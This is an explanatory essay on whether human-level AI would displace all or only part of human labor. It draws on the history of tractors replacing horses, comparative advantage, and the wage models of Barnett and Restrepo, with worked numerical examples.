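# Does Human-Level AI Imply Full or Only Partial Displacement of Human Labor?

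## What "human-level AI" and "displacement" mean

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that can do every paid task at least as well as a typical human worker. Economists, AI researchers and company executives disagree about whether it would end paid work or take over only part of it. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* traces the worry that machines will replace workers to 1589, when Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine because she feared it would turn her subjects into beggars. John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment" in 1930.

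At the end of 2026, the worry that AI will displace workers does not match the job statistics well. AI already does a good deal of expert work, including writing software, flagging possible tumors on scans and helping to draft medical reports. Generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, according to Chicago Booth Review. Yet US unemployment was 4.0% in November (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), after staying between 4.1% and 4.3% since March (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

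This calm is partly due to the supply of workers. The unemployment rate fell in November because about 178,000 people left the labor force, while payrolls shrank by 6,000, a change far too small to be statistically significant. With net immigration near zero, the economist Dean Baker said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

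Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, raise the possibility that AI is affecting hiring before it affects firing. Goldman Sachs expects the "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year and regards a wave of AI layoffs as delayed, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*. If AI had sharply slowed hiring, new graduates should be among the first to suffer. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with survey data for June, July and August 2026. Graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

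None of this settles what human-level AI would do, because no existing system can do every paid task.

### Three standards for "human-level"

The phrase "human-level" covers at least three standards, and they have different consequences for workers.

Under the average-worker standard, an AI is human-level if it does each paid task as well as a typical person who does it for a living. "Human-level AI" without qualification refers to this standard. Roughly half the people in any trade would still do better work than the AI, and some customers would presumably pay extra for them.

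Under the best-worker standard, the AI equals or beats the most skilled person at every task, so no worker is protected by being more skilled than the AI. No single human meets this standard, because nobody is both the best surgeon and the best roofer.

Company definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed meaning, fall between the two. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's description of an AI that can "match human performance at all tasks" with OpenAI's description of systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's definition requires better performance but covers fewer tasks. The word "most" matters because the remaining tasks could employ many people.

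The finite-cost standard comes from the economist Pascual Restrepo, who defines AGI as the point when people know how to automate all work with a finite amount of compute (computing power, measured in operations per second or in chip-hours). Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for putting the idea in economic terms. But a finite amount can still be enormous, so a method that needed a whole data center to replace one plumber would meet the standard even though no one would use it.

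### Able, cheaper and allowed

An AI can be capable of doing a task without displacing the person who does it. Suppose an AI can prepare a firm's accounts as well as an accountant who charges $1,000, but the computing costs $3,000. The firm keeps the accountant. If the cost of computing halves every year, it falls to $750 after two years, and the firm then has a reason to switch. But if the law requires a licensed accountant to sign the accounts, the firm must still pay one to sign, however cheap computing becomes.

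*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) distinguishes "technical substitutability", the share of tasks that AI could do in principle, from "actual adoption", the share in which it replaces labor given costs, profitability and other frictions. The paper builds on this distinction with a Marxian model in which only human labor creates new value, but the distinction is useful without that assumption.

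The length of the gap between the two is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, hiring people would stay cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. This is hard to believe for ordinary tasks. Twenty years of halving cuts a cost about a millionfold, so the machine would have to start out about a million times as expensive as the worker. The estimate is more plausible for a small set of tasks, such as those where an expensive system would save a worker only a few minutes a day.

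Definitions of AGI often blur these steps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a group of economic definitions that includes OpenAI's and a threshold common in forecasting, the automation of more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. That threshold is met once automating those roles is feasible, even if nobody has done it. The paper also notes an objection to all of these definitions, which is that a system can displace a worker by being cheap and running at large scale, without matching human thought at all.

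The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan focuses mostly on how AI moves from the lab to the workplace. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everybody out of work. This argument is about the speed of displacement. Slow adoption can delay displacement by years, but we can't infer from this whether it will eventually be full or partial.

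### Tasks and jobs

A task is a single piece of work, such as reading a scan or reconciling two columns of figures. A job is a bundle of tasks that one person does for pay. According to Chicago Booth Review, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their book *Messy Jobs* that AI can automate a task without automating the job around it, because most jobs consist of tasks that somebody must do together. A bookkeeper whose software does all the reconciling still chases missing receipts and explains the results to the owner. She may become busier if cheaper bookkeeping brings in more clients.

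This probably explains much of the present calm. It protects jobs less against human-level AI, which by definition can also chase the receipts and talk to the owner. If the bookkeeper still has a job then, it must be for some reason other than the AI being unable to do the work.

### Three measures of displacement

Full displacement means that almost nobody can earn a living by selling labor, because no one offers them a job or the pay is too low to live on. Partial displacement means that AI takes over many tasks and jobs while a large part of the population still earns a living from work. Forecasts that sound alike can differ on this point. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, which would be severe partial displacement. Elon Musk's prediction that "probably none of us will have a job" describes full displacement,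 although he expects work to become optional.

Employment is the most familiar measure, but the unemployment rate tracks it poorly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (those awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked). In October, 6.0 million Americans wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed under that definition. If nearly every worker lost their job and stopped looking for another, the official rate would drop towards zero. The share of people aged 16 and over who have a job avoids this problem, though it also falls as a country ages. It was 59.3% in November, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). This share can still mislead, because anyone who works a single paid hour in the survey week counts as employed.

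The second measure is wages, compared with the subsistence wage, which is the pay a person needs to buy food, shelter and energy. American wages average $38.10 an hour, far above that level. Whether they are rising after inflation depends on the data series. By Rainey's figures, hourly earnings grew 3.0% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought slightly less than a year earlier. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) reports that a broader series, which includes benefits, rose 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter.

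The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, land or computing power. In American business outside farming, it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, was 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

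It would be a mistake to attribute most of this decline to AI, because it began two decades before generative AI came into wide use. The labor share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, as the Federal Reserve official Barr said in a speech covered in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The share drops whenever output per hour grows faster than hourly pay. Over the latest year, output per hour rose 2.4% and real hourly compensation rose 0.7%.

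The three measures can change in different ways. Suppose 100 workers each earn $60,000 a year in an economy with a total income of $10 million, and a person needs $20,000 a year to subsist. Workers receive $6 million, or 60% of total income. The other rows show what could happen next.

| Case | Jobs | Yearly pay | Total income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | $60,000 | $10 million | 60% |
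| Income grows sixfold, pay stays flat | 100 | $60,000 | $60 million | 10% |
| Half the jobs disappear, remaining pay doubles | 50 | $120,000 | $10 million | 60% |
| Income grows sixfold, pay collapses | 100 | $15,000 | $60 million | 2.5% |

When income grows sixfold and pay stays flat, everyone still has a job and can buy what they bought before, but the owners' income rises from $4 million to $54 million and the labor share falls to 10%. Someone who looked only at the labor share would mistake this for a disaster for employment, and would see no change in the case where half the workers lose their jobs. The case where pay collapses to $15,000 counts as full displacement, even though everyone has a job, because nobody can live on that amount.

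### What sets pay

The marginal product of labor, the extra output from one more worker, largely determines which of these cases comes about. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and a fifth raises the total to 460. The fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. If each loaf brings in $3 after ingredients, the owner gains $180 a day from hiring her and will pay up to that much. If the owner offers much less, a rival bakery can profit by hiring her away. Since the bakers are interchangeable, all five end up earning about $180. The average baker makes 92 loaves, worth $276, and the remaining $96 or so per baker goes to whoever owns the ovens.

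This reasoning assumes a competitive market. Thompson and colleagues point out that Restrepo's model relies on the same assumption, and that it could fail if the owners of AI systems gained overwhelming political power.

A new machine can raise or lower the baker's pay. It is a complement to her work if it raises her marginal product. With a larger oven, for example, she might add 90 loaves a day, worth $270. It is a substitute if it does the same work she does. Once a machine can add the same 60 loaves for $50 a day, no owner has a reason to pay a baker more than $50, so her pay falls to the cost of the machine, which may or may not be enough to live on.

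AI can replace human labor and amplify it at the same time, and much of the disagreement about its effects is over which will dominate. Narayanan expects AI mainly to amplify what people can do. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes work by the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo that separates a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, from effects that raise the demand for labor. One of these is reinstatement, the appearance of new tasks for people, which did a lot to keep people at work after earlier waves of automation. Reinstatement is much less dependable with human-level AI, because the AI could do the new tasks too.

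The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. If an hour on a chip can earn $10 in drug research, using that hour to answer telephones costs $10, even if the electricity costs only 50 cents.

Five proposed reasons why people might go on working alongside human-level AI draw on these ideas:

- Comparative advantage: computing power may be scarce enough that its owners put it to its most valuable uses and leave people the tasks that they can do at a lower opportunity cost.
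- Demand for human providers: customers may value some goods and services partly because a person provides them.
- Legal requirements: some laws reserve a task for a licensed human, however well a machine can do it.
- Liability: firms and their clients may want a person who can answer for a mistake.
- Physical limits: much work requires a body as well as a mind, and robots take materials, energy and time to build.

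## Working horses and the limits of comparative advantage

Engines replaced nearly all working horses in about forty years. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960, while the number of tractors climbed above 4.5 million. The number of horses off the farm fell even faster, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925.

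In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief used this decline to warn of what technology could do to human workers. He was still making this argument in 1982, when US unemployment topped 10%. His forecast did badly. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that unemployment has generally stayed far below its 1982 peak, real wages have not fallen as he feared, and most economists now scoff at the comparison. But the comparison is worth reconsidering because human-level AI could do all human tasks, while the machines of Leontief's time could do only some.

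### From steam to the tractor

Earlier machines had not ended the demand for working horses. The Liverpool and Manchester railway cut the number of daily coaches on its route from 29 in early 1830 to one in 1833. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. By 1900, people had been wrongly predicting the end of the working horse for seventy years.

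The tractor also looked like a partial substitute at first. Early gasoline models could plow but could not cultivate a field of growing crops, and the first general-purpose tractor that could do both arrived only in 1924. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), written for the US Department of Agriculture, found that by 1956 the remaining animals mostly pulled light implements such as planters, and that two-thirds of the farms still working them did so on fewer than ten days a year. Horses kept the tasks that suited them best, but there was little of that work to do.

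Most of the decline came from reduced breeding. As the price of a grown horse fell relative to the cost of raising a colt, breeders cut back, and by 1931 they were producing only half the colts needed to keep numbers steady. Slaughter became common later, rising from 6% of the animals that disappeared from farms in 1940 to about 40% between 1948 and 1958.

Horses also lost value in places that had hardly any tractors. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, only 1.3% of farms had one in 1925, but horse prices had already halved since 1920. Olmstead and Rhode attribute this partly to northern farms and cities selling off animals they no longer needed. Similarly, a roofer's pay could fall before any robot can roof a house, if enough displaced office workers take up roofing.

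### Ricardo's argument with two goods

The usual reply to Leontief is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed in the early nineteenth century to explain trade between countries. A country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade by specializing in what it makes at a lower opportunity cost than its trading partners. The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI. Suppose there are two goods, reports and repairs, and the AI is better at both.

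| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Human | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

The human gives up fewer reports for each repair than the AI does, so she should do repairs. If she moves one hour from reports to repairs, she completes four more repairs and one fewer report. The AI can then do four fewer repairs, which frees 12 minutes, enough to write two reports. The total number of repairs stays the same and the total number of reports rises by one, even though the human is worse than the AI at both jobs.

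This shows which job she should do, but her pay depends on the price of the AI's time. Suppose an AI-hour rents for $50, the AI makes both goods, and there are no other costs. A report then costs $5 and a repair $2.50. She cannot charge more than $2.50 for a repair, because her customers would use the AI instead. She can do four repairs an hour, so she earns $10 an hour, compared with $5 for writing reports.

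If the rent of an AI-hour falls to 50 cents, a repair costs 2.5 cents and she earns 10 cents an hour. But her comparative advantage is unchanged, so she should still do repairs.

She is not necessarily poorer, because reports and repairs have become cheaper too, and an hour's pay still buys four repairs or two reports. Whether she is poorer depends on the price of everything else. Suppose the food, shelter and energy she needs cost $40 a day. At $10 an hour she earns that in four hours, but at $0.10 an hour she would need 400 hours. If those prices also fell a hundredfold, to $0.40 a day, four hours would be enough again.

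Some of these prices probably would fall. AI could cut the labor cost of growing wheat or building a house. But it can't create more land in the same way, and data centers may compete with households for electricity. The test is therefore whether wages would cover subsistence at the prices that hold once AI is cheap.

A horse can have a comparative advantage over a tractor and still not be worth keeping. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* compares a hypothetical horse that can plow one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of freight a day with a tractor that can plow five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has a comparative advantage in plowing. If it plows one acre, the tractor is free to haul another 10 ton-miles. But if hauling those 10 ton-miles earns less than the horse costs to keep, the owner does better without the horse.

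Cheaper feed did not keep horses in work either. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but a horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and a lot of the farmer's time. By 1944, farmers were spending 760 million fewer hours a year looking after draft animals than in 1917–1921.

Ricardo's argument does not rule out the same result for people as for working horses. Dillon points out in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular threshold.

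### The case that work survives

Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, argues that wages and the price of compute will adjust until people have work. In his account, firms give a task to a worker when her cost per unit of output, w/L, is less than that of compute, c/A. Here w is the hourly wage, L is the amount she produces in an hour, c is the price of a unit of compute, and A is the amount a unit of compute produces.

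Rearranging the rule gives the highest wage she can charge, c × L/A. For repairs this is $50 × 4/20, or $10 as before. If AI becomes better at everything, A rises and firms paying the old wage switch to AI. But the switch reduces demand for labor and raises demand for compute, so w falls relative to c until people are cheaper than AI for some tasks. Hendrickson adds that cheap labor gives firms a reason to invent new tasks that use it.

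This is a good argument that some human work would remain, but a much weaker one about pay, because people stay employed by accepting a lower relative wage. Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage is little comfort if everyone lives at subsistence. New tasks help people only if the AI's advantage is smaller in them than in the old ones. Someone who can already do repairs, where the AI is five times as productive, gains nothing from a new task where it is 50 times as productive.

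The human's pay therefore depends heavily on c. If AI becomes ten times as productive at both jobs and an AI-hour still rents for $50, her pay drops to $1. If the rent rises to $500 because each AI-hour now produces more, her pay stays at $10.

The economist Noah Smith thinks the rent could stay high. His much-criticized essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) relies on the fact that AI needs compute and people do not. Suppose a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the compute for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering to get $1,000 of medical care, so it is better to let the AI do the engineering and the human see the patient.

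The example assumes that there isn't enough compute to do both. If someone can supply another unit for $100 an hour, they will, and that unit can see the patient. As owners keep adding compute, competition pushes its price towards the cost of adding more, however valuable its best use is. One commenter on *What about the horses* writes that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. This is a little unfair to Smith, because an AI worker needs a chip to run on and chips take much longer than 20 minutes to make, though people can still build chips faster than they can raise children.

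Smith has two replies. The first is that abundance never makes opportunity cost irrelevant, because a richer society has more to spend and bids up the price of AI's best uses, so demand for compute grows along with supply. That is possible, but his argument requires demand to keep pace with supply indefinitely, and he gives no reason why it must. His second reply is that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years, which suggests that compute has bottlenecks of its own. This is better evidence, although the cost of each computation has fallen enormously over the same decades.

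Energy is a harder problem for Smith, because both people and AI need it. He accepts that the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food. Horses lost cropland in a similar way. At their peak in 1915, American horses and mules ate the output of 93 million acres of cropland. By 1960 they needed only 5 million, and farmers were using most of the rest to produce food and fiber for people.

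In an introduction added to the essay in 2026, Smith says he only ever claimed that good jobs were possible. He now recommends laws to stop data centers from using too much land and energy, so his optimism is partly a prediction that such laws will pass.

### Were engines perfect substitutes for horses?

Maxwell Tabarrok offers a different defense in *What about the horses* (2025). Two inputs are perfect substitutes if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. An AI that was a perfect substitute for people and did the work of ten programmers would also do the work of exactly ten mechanics or ten piano teachers. Tabarrok thinks engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything. He argues that AI is different because it might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, so people can specialize in the work where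 AI's advantage is smallest.

Tabarrok is right that uneven AI abilities help workers. In the two-good example, if the AI becomes ten times better only at reports, the human still earns $10 an hour from repairs and can buy ten times as many reports with it. But Tabarrok also notes that people may produce more and still earn less, if AI makes the goods they produce so abundant that prices fall faster than their output rises.

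But the history of the tractor does not fit his account of horses. For decades tractors were much better at some jobs than at others, and most farms that bought one kept their horses for the rest. Tractors' uneven abilities delayed the horses' decline but did not prevent it. Tractors kept improving at the jobs they had been bad at, and by the 1950s the work left for horses was worth too little to pay for their keep.

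Tabarrok also argues that new technology can raise human productivity, since a farmer, unlike a horse, can drive a tractor. He adds that the people who own AI will have more income and may spend it on things that people make. Both points are sound for AI that lacks some human abilities. With human-level AI, though, the tractor can drive itself. Whether AI's owners would still pay for human work then depends on whether they want a human to do it.

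In a simple model from the discussion under *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, investors can either equip a human worker or build a fully automated operation. With standard parameter values, wages hold steady only if the technology that people use improves at least a third as fast as full automation does. If automation improves by 10% a year, the technology that people use must improve by about 3.3% a year. If it improves by only 1–2%, wages eventually fall below subsistence.

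*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes a similar race. Labor income shrinks as fewer tasks need people, unless better tools and more capital make the remaining human work valuable enough to compensate.

### Barnett's production function

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that human-level AI could push wages below subsistence. He treats AI systems as an enormous addition to the labor force and uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how capital and labor combine to produce output. A formula of this type, as *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) writes it, is:

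Y = K^α × (H + φa)^(1−α)

Here Y is total output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, H is human labor and a is the amount of AI. Each unit of AI does the work of φ people, and α is the share of income that goes to capital, often taken to be about a third. The wage is the marginal product of labor:

w = (1−α) × (K / (H + φa))^α

Wages therefore depend on the amount of capital per worker, counting AI as workers. If AI makes the effective workforce 1,000 times larger and capital stays the same, the wage falls to a tenth of its old level, which would take the current American average from $38.10 an hour to $3.81. The wage falls because more workers share the same capital, just as the fifth baker adds less than the fourth because they share the same ovens.

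Investors would soon build more machines, because with so many workers per machine, new ones would be very profitable. Once capital had also grown a thousandfold, the wage would return to its original level. Tabarrok, who summarizes Barnett's model, accepts that this recovery could take a long time if AI multiplies faster than factories do.

In the longer run, wages depend on whether anything besides labor and capital is scarce. If the best sites for factories are already in use, doubling both labor and capital gives less than double the output, and wages stay lower even after capital catches up. Suppose land is fixed in quantity and receives 10% of income. When labor and capital both grow a thousandfold, the wage settles at about half its old level, and the rent on an acre of land rises about 500-fold. An hour's pay would then rent roughly a thousandth as much land as before. These figures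 assume that land's share of income stays at 10%, but it would be lower if producers found ways to do without land. Still, they show how someone could fail the subsistence test in an economy that had become hundreds of times richer.

Even if wages recover fully, human workers' share of total income would fall from two-thirds to about 0.07%, because humans would make up only one-thousandth of the effective workforce.

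Technology could offset the damage to wages, and in this example doubling overall productivity would be enough to make up for the fixed supply of land. Barnett allows that AI could speed up innovation enough to more than offset its downward pressure on wages. He reportedly puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 33% within 20 years and 67% within a century. These probabilities reflect his judgment about which effect will be larger, since the formula doesn't include time.

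I find Barnett's assumption of perfect substitution less important than it looks.

When abilities vary across tasks, a person's pay is still capped at c × L/A for her best task. Specializing in that task raises L/A but does not stop c from falling. Restrepo reaches a similar result in a model where the compute needed to replace a worker sets the wage.

### What horses lacked

Horses could not retrain, owned nothing and had no vote. These differences matter in different ways, and only some of them affect wages.

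The tractor displaced people as well as horses. By 1960 it had cut the need for farm labor by about 1.7 million workers, equal to 24% of farm employment that year. Unlike horses, people could retrain, and many who left farming took jobs elsewhere. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) strongly emphasizes this difference. It argues that when a machine makes one product cheaper, customers spend the savings on something else, and demand for human labor disappears only if nothing they buy has any human work in it.

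In Albrecht's example, 15% of spending still goes to products in which human labor makes up at least 30% of the value, so workers receive at least 4.5% of income. The 15% and the 30% are assumptions. If workers start with half of all income and their share falls to 4.5%, the economy must grow about elevenfold for their total pay to stay the same.

Retraining also worked for farmhands because a tractor could not work in a shop or an office, whereas human-level AI could. In the two-good example, a worker who moves from reports to repairs doubles her pay, but that means going from $5 to $10 when an AI-hour rents for $50, and only from $0.05 to $0.10 when it rents for $0.50.

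When demand for horses fell, breeders raised fewer of them, which limited the surplus. The number of human workers would not shrink nearly as quickly, so more of the adjustment would have to come through lower pay.

Ownership mainly affects who receives the income from AI. Someone with $30,000 a year in dividends can live on them whatever happens to wages, but the dividends do not make her work more valuable to an employer. They can affect wages indirectly if owners spend their money on human services. They also raise her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will work, so she may turn down a job at $2 an hour that someone with no savings would have to take. In *Why AI Advancements May Push Some Workers Out of the Labor Force*, Leukhina (2026) uses a simple model of comparative advantage to explain how AI could lead some people to stop working.

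Voting can affect both, depending on what people vote for and whether governments still listen to voters whose work they no longer need. A tax on AI owners that pays for a basic income redistributes money but leaves the marginal product of labor roughly unchanged. A cap on data centers makes compute scarcer. If it kept the rent for an AI-hour at $50 instead of $0.50, the repairer would earn $10 an hour instead of 10 cents, though everyone would pay more for reports and repairs.

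## An economy in which computing power can do any job

If AI can do every job, a person's pay is limited by the price of the compute that could replace her. So far we have assumed that price, using $50 or 50 cents per AI-hour. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to the price of compute and to wages when compute can do all work and its quantity keeps growing.

### People plus compute

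In his model, the amount done of any kind of work is:

X = L + Q/α

Here L is the hours people spend on the work, Q is the compute used for it, and α is the compute needed to match one hour of human effort. If matching an hour of bookkeeping takes 5 units of compute, then 100 hours from bookkeepers plus 500 units of compute give 200 hours' worth of bookkeeping. For physical work, "compute" also includes the energy to run the machines. The economy turns all the kinds of work into total output.

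The model assumes that AGI arrives, which means that α is finite for every kind of work. Restrepo treats a preference for human providers as a higher α. The model also assumes that total compute grows without limit. He notes that the world's computers went from about 10^15 operations per second in 1980 to 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 more recently, and he cites an estimate that they could eventually reach 10^54.

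### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Bottleneck work is work that the economy needs to keep growing. More exactly, if total output grows without limit, either the amount of bottleneck work or the value of an extra unit of it must also grow without limit. Likely examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science.

Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing, without its price rising above some ceiling. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics as examples.

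The price ceiling makes supplementary work rarer than this list suggests. Suppose the number of live concerts is fixed and the audience becomes a thousand times richer. Concerts are supplementary if nobody will ever pay more than $500 for a ticket, but they are a bottleneck if ticket prices keep rising with income, even though the economy could easily survive without them. The economist Seth Benzell suggests in a podcast with Andrey Fradkin (*Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*) that work is supplementary if other work can replace it fairly well. But in the formula he has in mind, which economists often use to combine tasks, the price of a fixed input rises without limit unless the other inputs are perfect substitutes for it.

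AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, either output would stop growing or the value of their work would keep rising, because the number of people is limited. Output keeps growing, since compute can do every job and its supply keeps increasing. The value of the work therefore rises until it exceeds the cost of using compute, and someone then automates it for a profit. Supplementary work can stay with people because its price may settle below the cost of compute.

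### Why this does not contradict Ricardo

Restrepo argues in *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for his paper, that AI should not make only bread and leave the wine to people, although comparative advantage seems to imply that AI and people should do different jobs. Under that division, the supply of bread would keep growing while the supply of wine stood still, and people would be poorly served by plenty of bread and hardly any wine.

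In the two-good example, an AI-hour produces 10 reports or 20 repairs, and a human hour produces one report or four repairs. Suppose customers want one report with every repair, and people supply 100 hours of work a day.

With 40 AI-hours a day, complete specialization works perfectly. The AI writes 400 reports and people do 400 repairs. With 4,000 AI-hours, specialization would produce 40,000 reports and still only 400 repairs. It is much better for the AI to spend 2,680 hours on reports and 1,320 on repairs. It then writes 26,800 reports and does 26,400 repairs, and people do another 400 repairs.

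People still do only repairs, where they have a comparative advantage, but they now do just 1.5% of all repairs. This is consistent with Ricardo's argument, which requires only one of the two trading partners to specialize. A partner that is far larger than the other makes both goods and sets their relative price.

### What a worker earns

An hour of human repair work saves 12 minutes of AI time. The AI takes six minutes to write a report and three to do a repair, so in 12 minutes it can produce 1.33 pairs of one report and one repair. The worker's marginal product, and therefore her pay, is 1.33 pairs an hour.

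| AI-hours a day | Pairs produced a day | Hourly pay, in pairs | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 400 | 2,800 | 1.33 | 4.8% |
| 4,000 | 26,800 | 1.33 | 0.5% |
| 40,000 | 266,800 | 1.33 | 0.05% |

Once the AI does both jobs, further growth in compute leaves the number of pairs an hour's pay can buy unchanged. Restrepo's general formulas, for the case where all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills, are:

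Y = A × (Q + CEU × H)

w = A × CEU

Y is total output, Q is now total compute, H is the number of human hours and A is the output from one unit of compute. CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute that an hour of a person's work saves in the task where it saves the most. In the example, A is 6.67 pairs and CEU is 0.2 AI-hours. Multiplying them gives a wage of 1.33 pairs an hour.

The first formula adds compute and labor together. Before AGI, more compute makes workers more valuable because there are jobs that only people can do. After AGI, more compute increases output by itself and doesn't raise the value of an hour of human work.

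People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than A × CEU, because if they earned more, automating their jobs would be profitable. They can have steady work, but their pay can't keep rising forever.

The labor share falls towards zero because total income grows with compute and wages do not. If everyone in the example with 4,000 AI-hours stopped working, output would fall by only 0.5%. The paper's title refers to how small this loss would be.

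To roughly gauge the real-world scale, Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second. At the lower figure, 4 billion workers are equivalent to 4×10^25 operations per second. When machines provide 100 times that computing power, labor's share is 1/101, or about 1%.

AI chips are a long way from this. Their total capacity passed that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the total capacity matches roughly 1.5 million brains at the lower estimate. It would have to double about 18 times for labor's share to fall to 1%.

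These figures are only illustrative, because the outcome depends on how much compute an AI needs to do a person's job, which could be far more or far less than a brain uses. If an AI needed a hundredth as much as a brain, labor's share would reach 1% about seven doublings sooner.

Most income would go to the owners of compute, who are currently few. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI.

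The flat-wage result also assumes that technology doesn't improve. In a second version of Restrepo's model, AI also does scientific research, and better technology raises the output from both compute and labor. If compute grows by 20% a year and ideas get harder to find at a rate that limits technological progress to 10%, output grows by about 30% a year. By the same formula, wages grow by about 10%, which would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but the labor share still tends to zero.

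### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also shows that, in his model, total wages cannot be lower after AGI than before it. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would earn what they earned before AGI, and the rest of the economy would lose the value of their work. A competitive economy already uses its workers and compute as productively as it can, so the move can't raise total output. The workers must therefore produce at least as much outside the zone as inside it. In the two-good example, they would earn 0.8 pairs an hour inside the zone and 1.33 outside.

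The argument applies only to the total. Someone who can do just one job may earn less than before, even if average pay rises.

It also requires that people and compute be the only scarce resources. Suppose a farmer in the zone grows $30,000 worth of food a year on five acres. If land rents for $500 an acre, she keeps $27,500. If data centers and solar farms outside the zone push the rent up to $6,000 an acre, she keeps nothing and can no longer afford the land, even though she grows as much food as before.

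This is largely why Restrepo is more optimistic about wages than Barnett, who assumes that AI workers share a limited amount of capital and land with human workers. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy. He also argues that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and that people own land just as they own their labor. This second reply is weak because many people own no land.

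Benzell and Fradkin are also skeptical of the zone, and Fradkin calls the argument for it "ridiculous". Benzell points out that a powerful AI might use up the resources the zone needs, and that investors may stop paying for tools and training that make people productive when investing in AI earns more. Even so, Benzell thinks there is about a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and Fradkin puts it at about 80%. Benzell is also more than 90% confident that the labor share will fall a great deal, perhaps to between 5% and 20%, but he thinks it is unlikely to drop below 1% in that time.

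### Smooth and abrupt transitions

How wages get to their final level depends on whether compute or algorithms are in short supply.

If compute is scarce, firms know how to automate a task long before automating it is worthwhile, like the firm that kept its accountant because the computing cost more. Firms begin to automate one of a worker's tasks once AI can do it for no more than she costs. Her pay then falls gradually with the price of compute while she and her colleagues move to tasks that need more compute. After they have all moved, pay can rise again. By the time firms automate her most demanding task, she already earns no more than the AI costs, so her pay doesn't drop suddenly.

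If algorithms are scarce, then compute is plentiful, and firms adopt each new method as soon as somebody discovers it. Suppose there are 4,000 AI-hours a day, but the AI can only write reports. Reports are then almost free, repairs are scarce, and a repairer earns nearly four pairs an hour. When somebody works out how to automate repairs, the repairer's pay drops to 1.33 pairs an hour, while total output rises from 400 pairs to 26,800.

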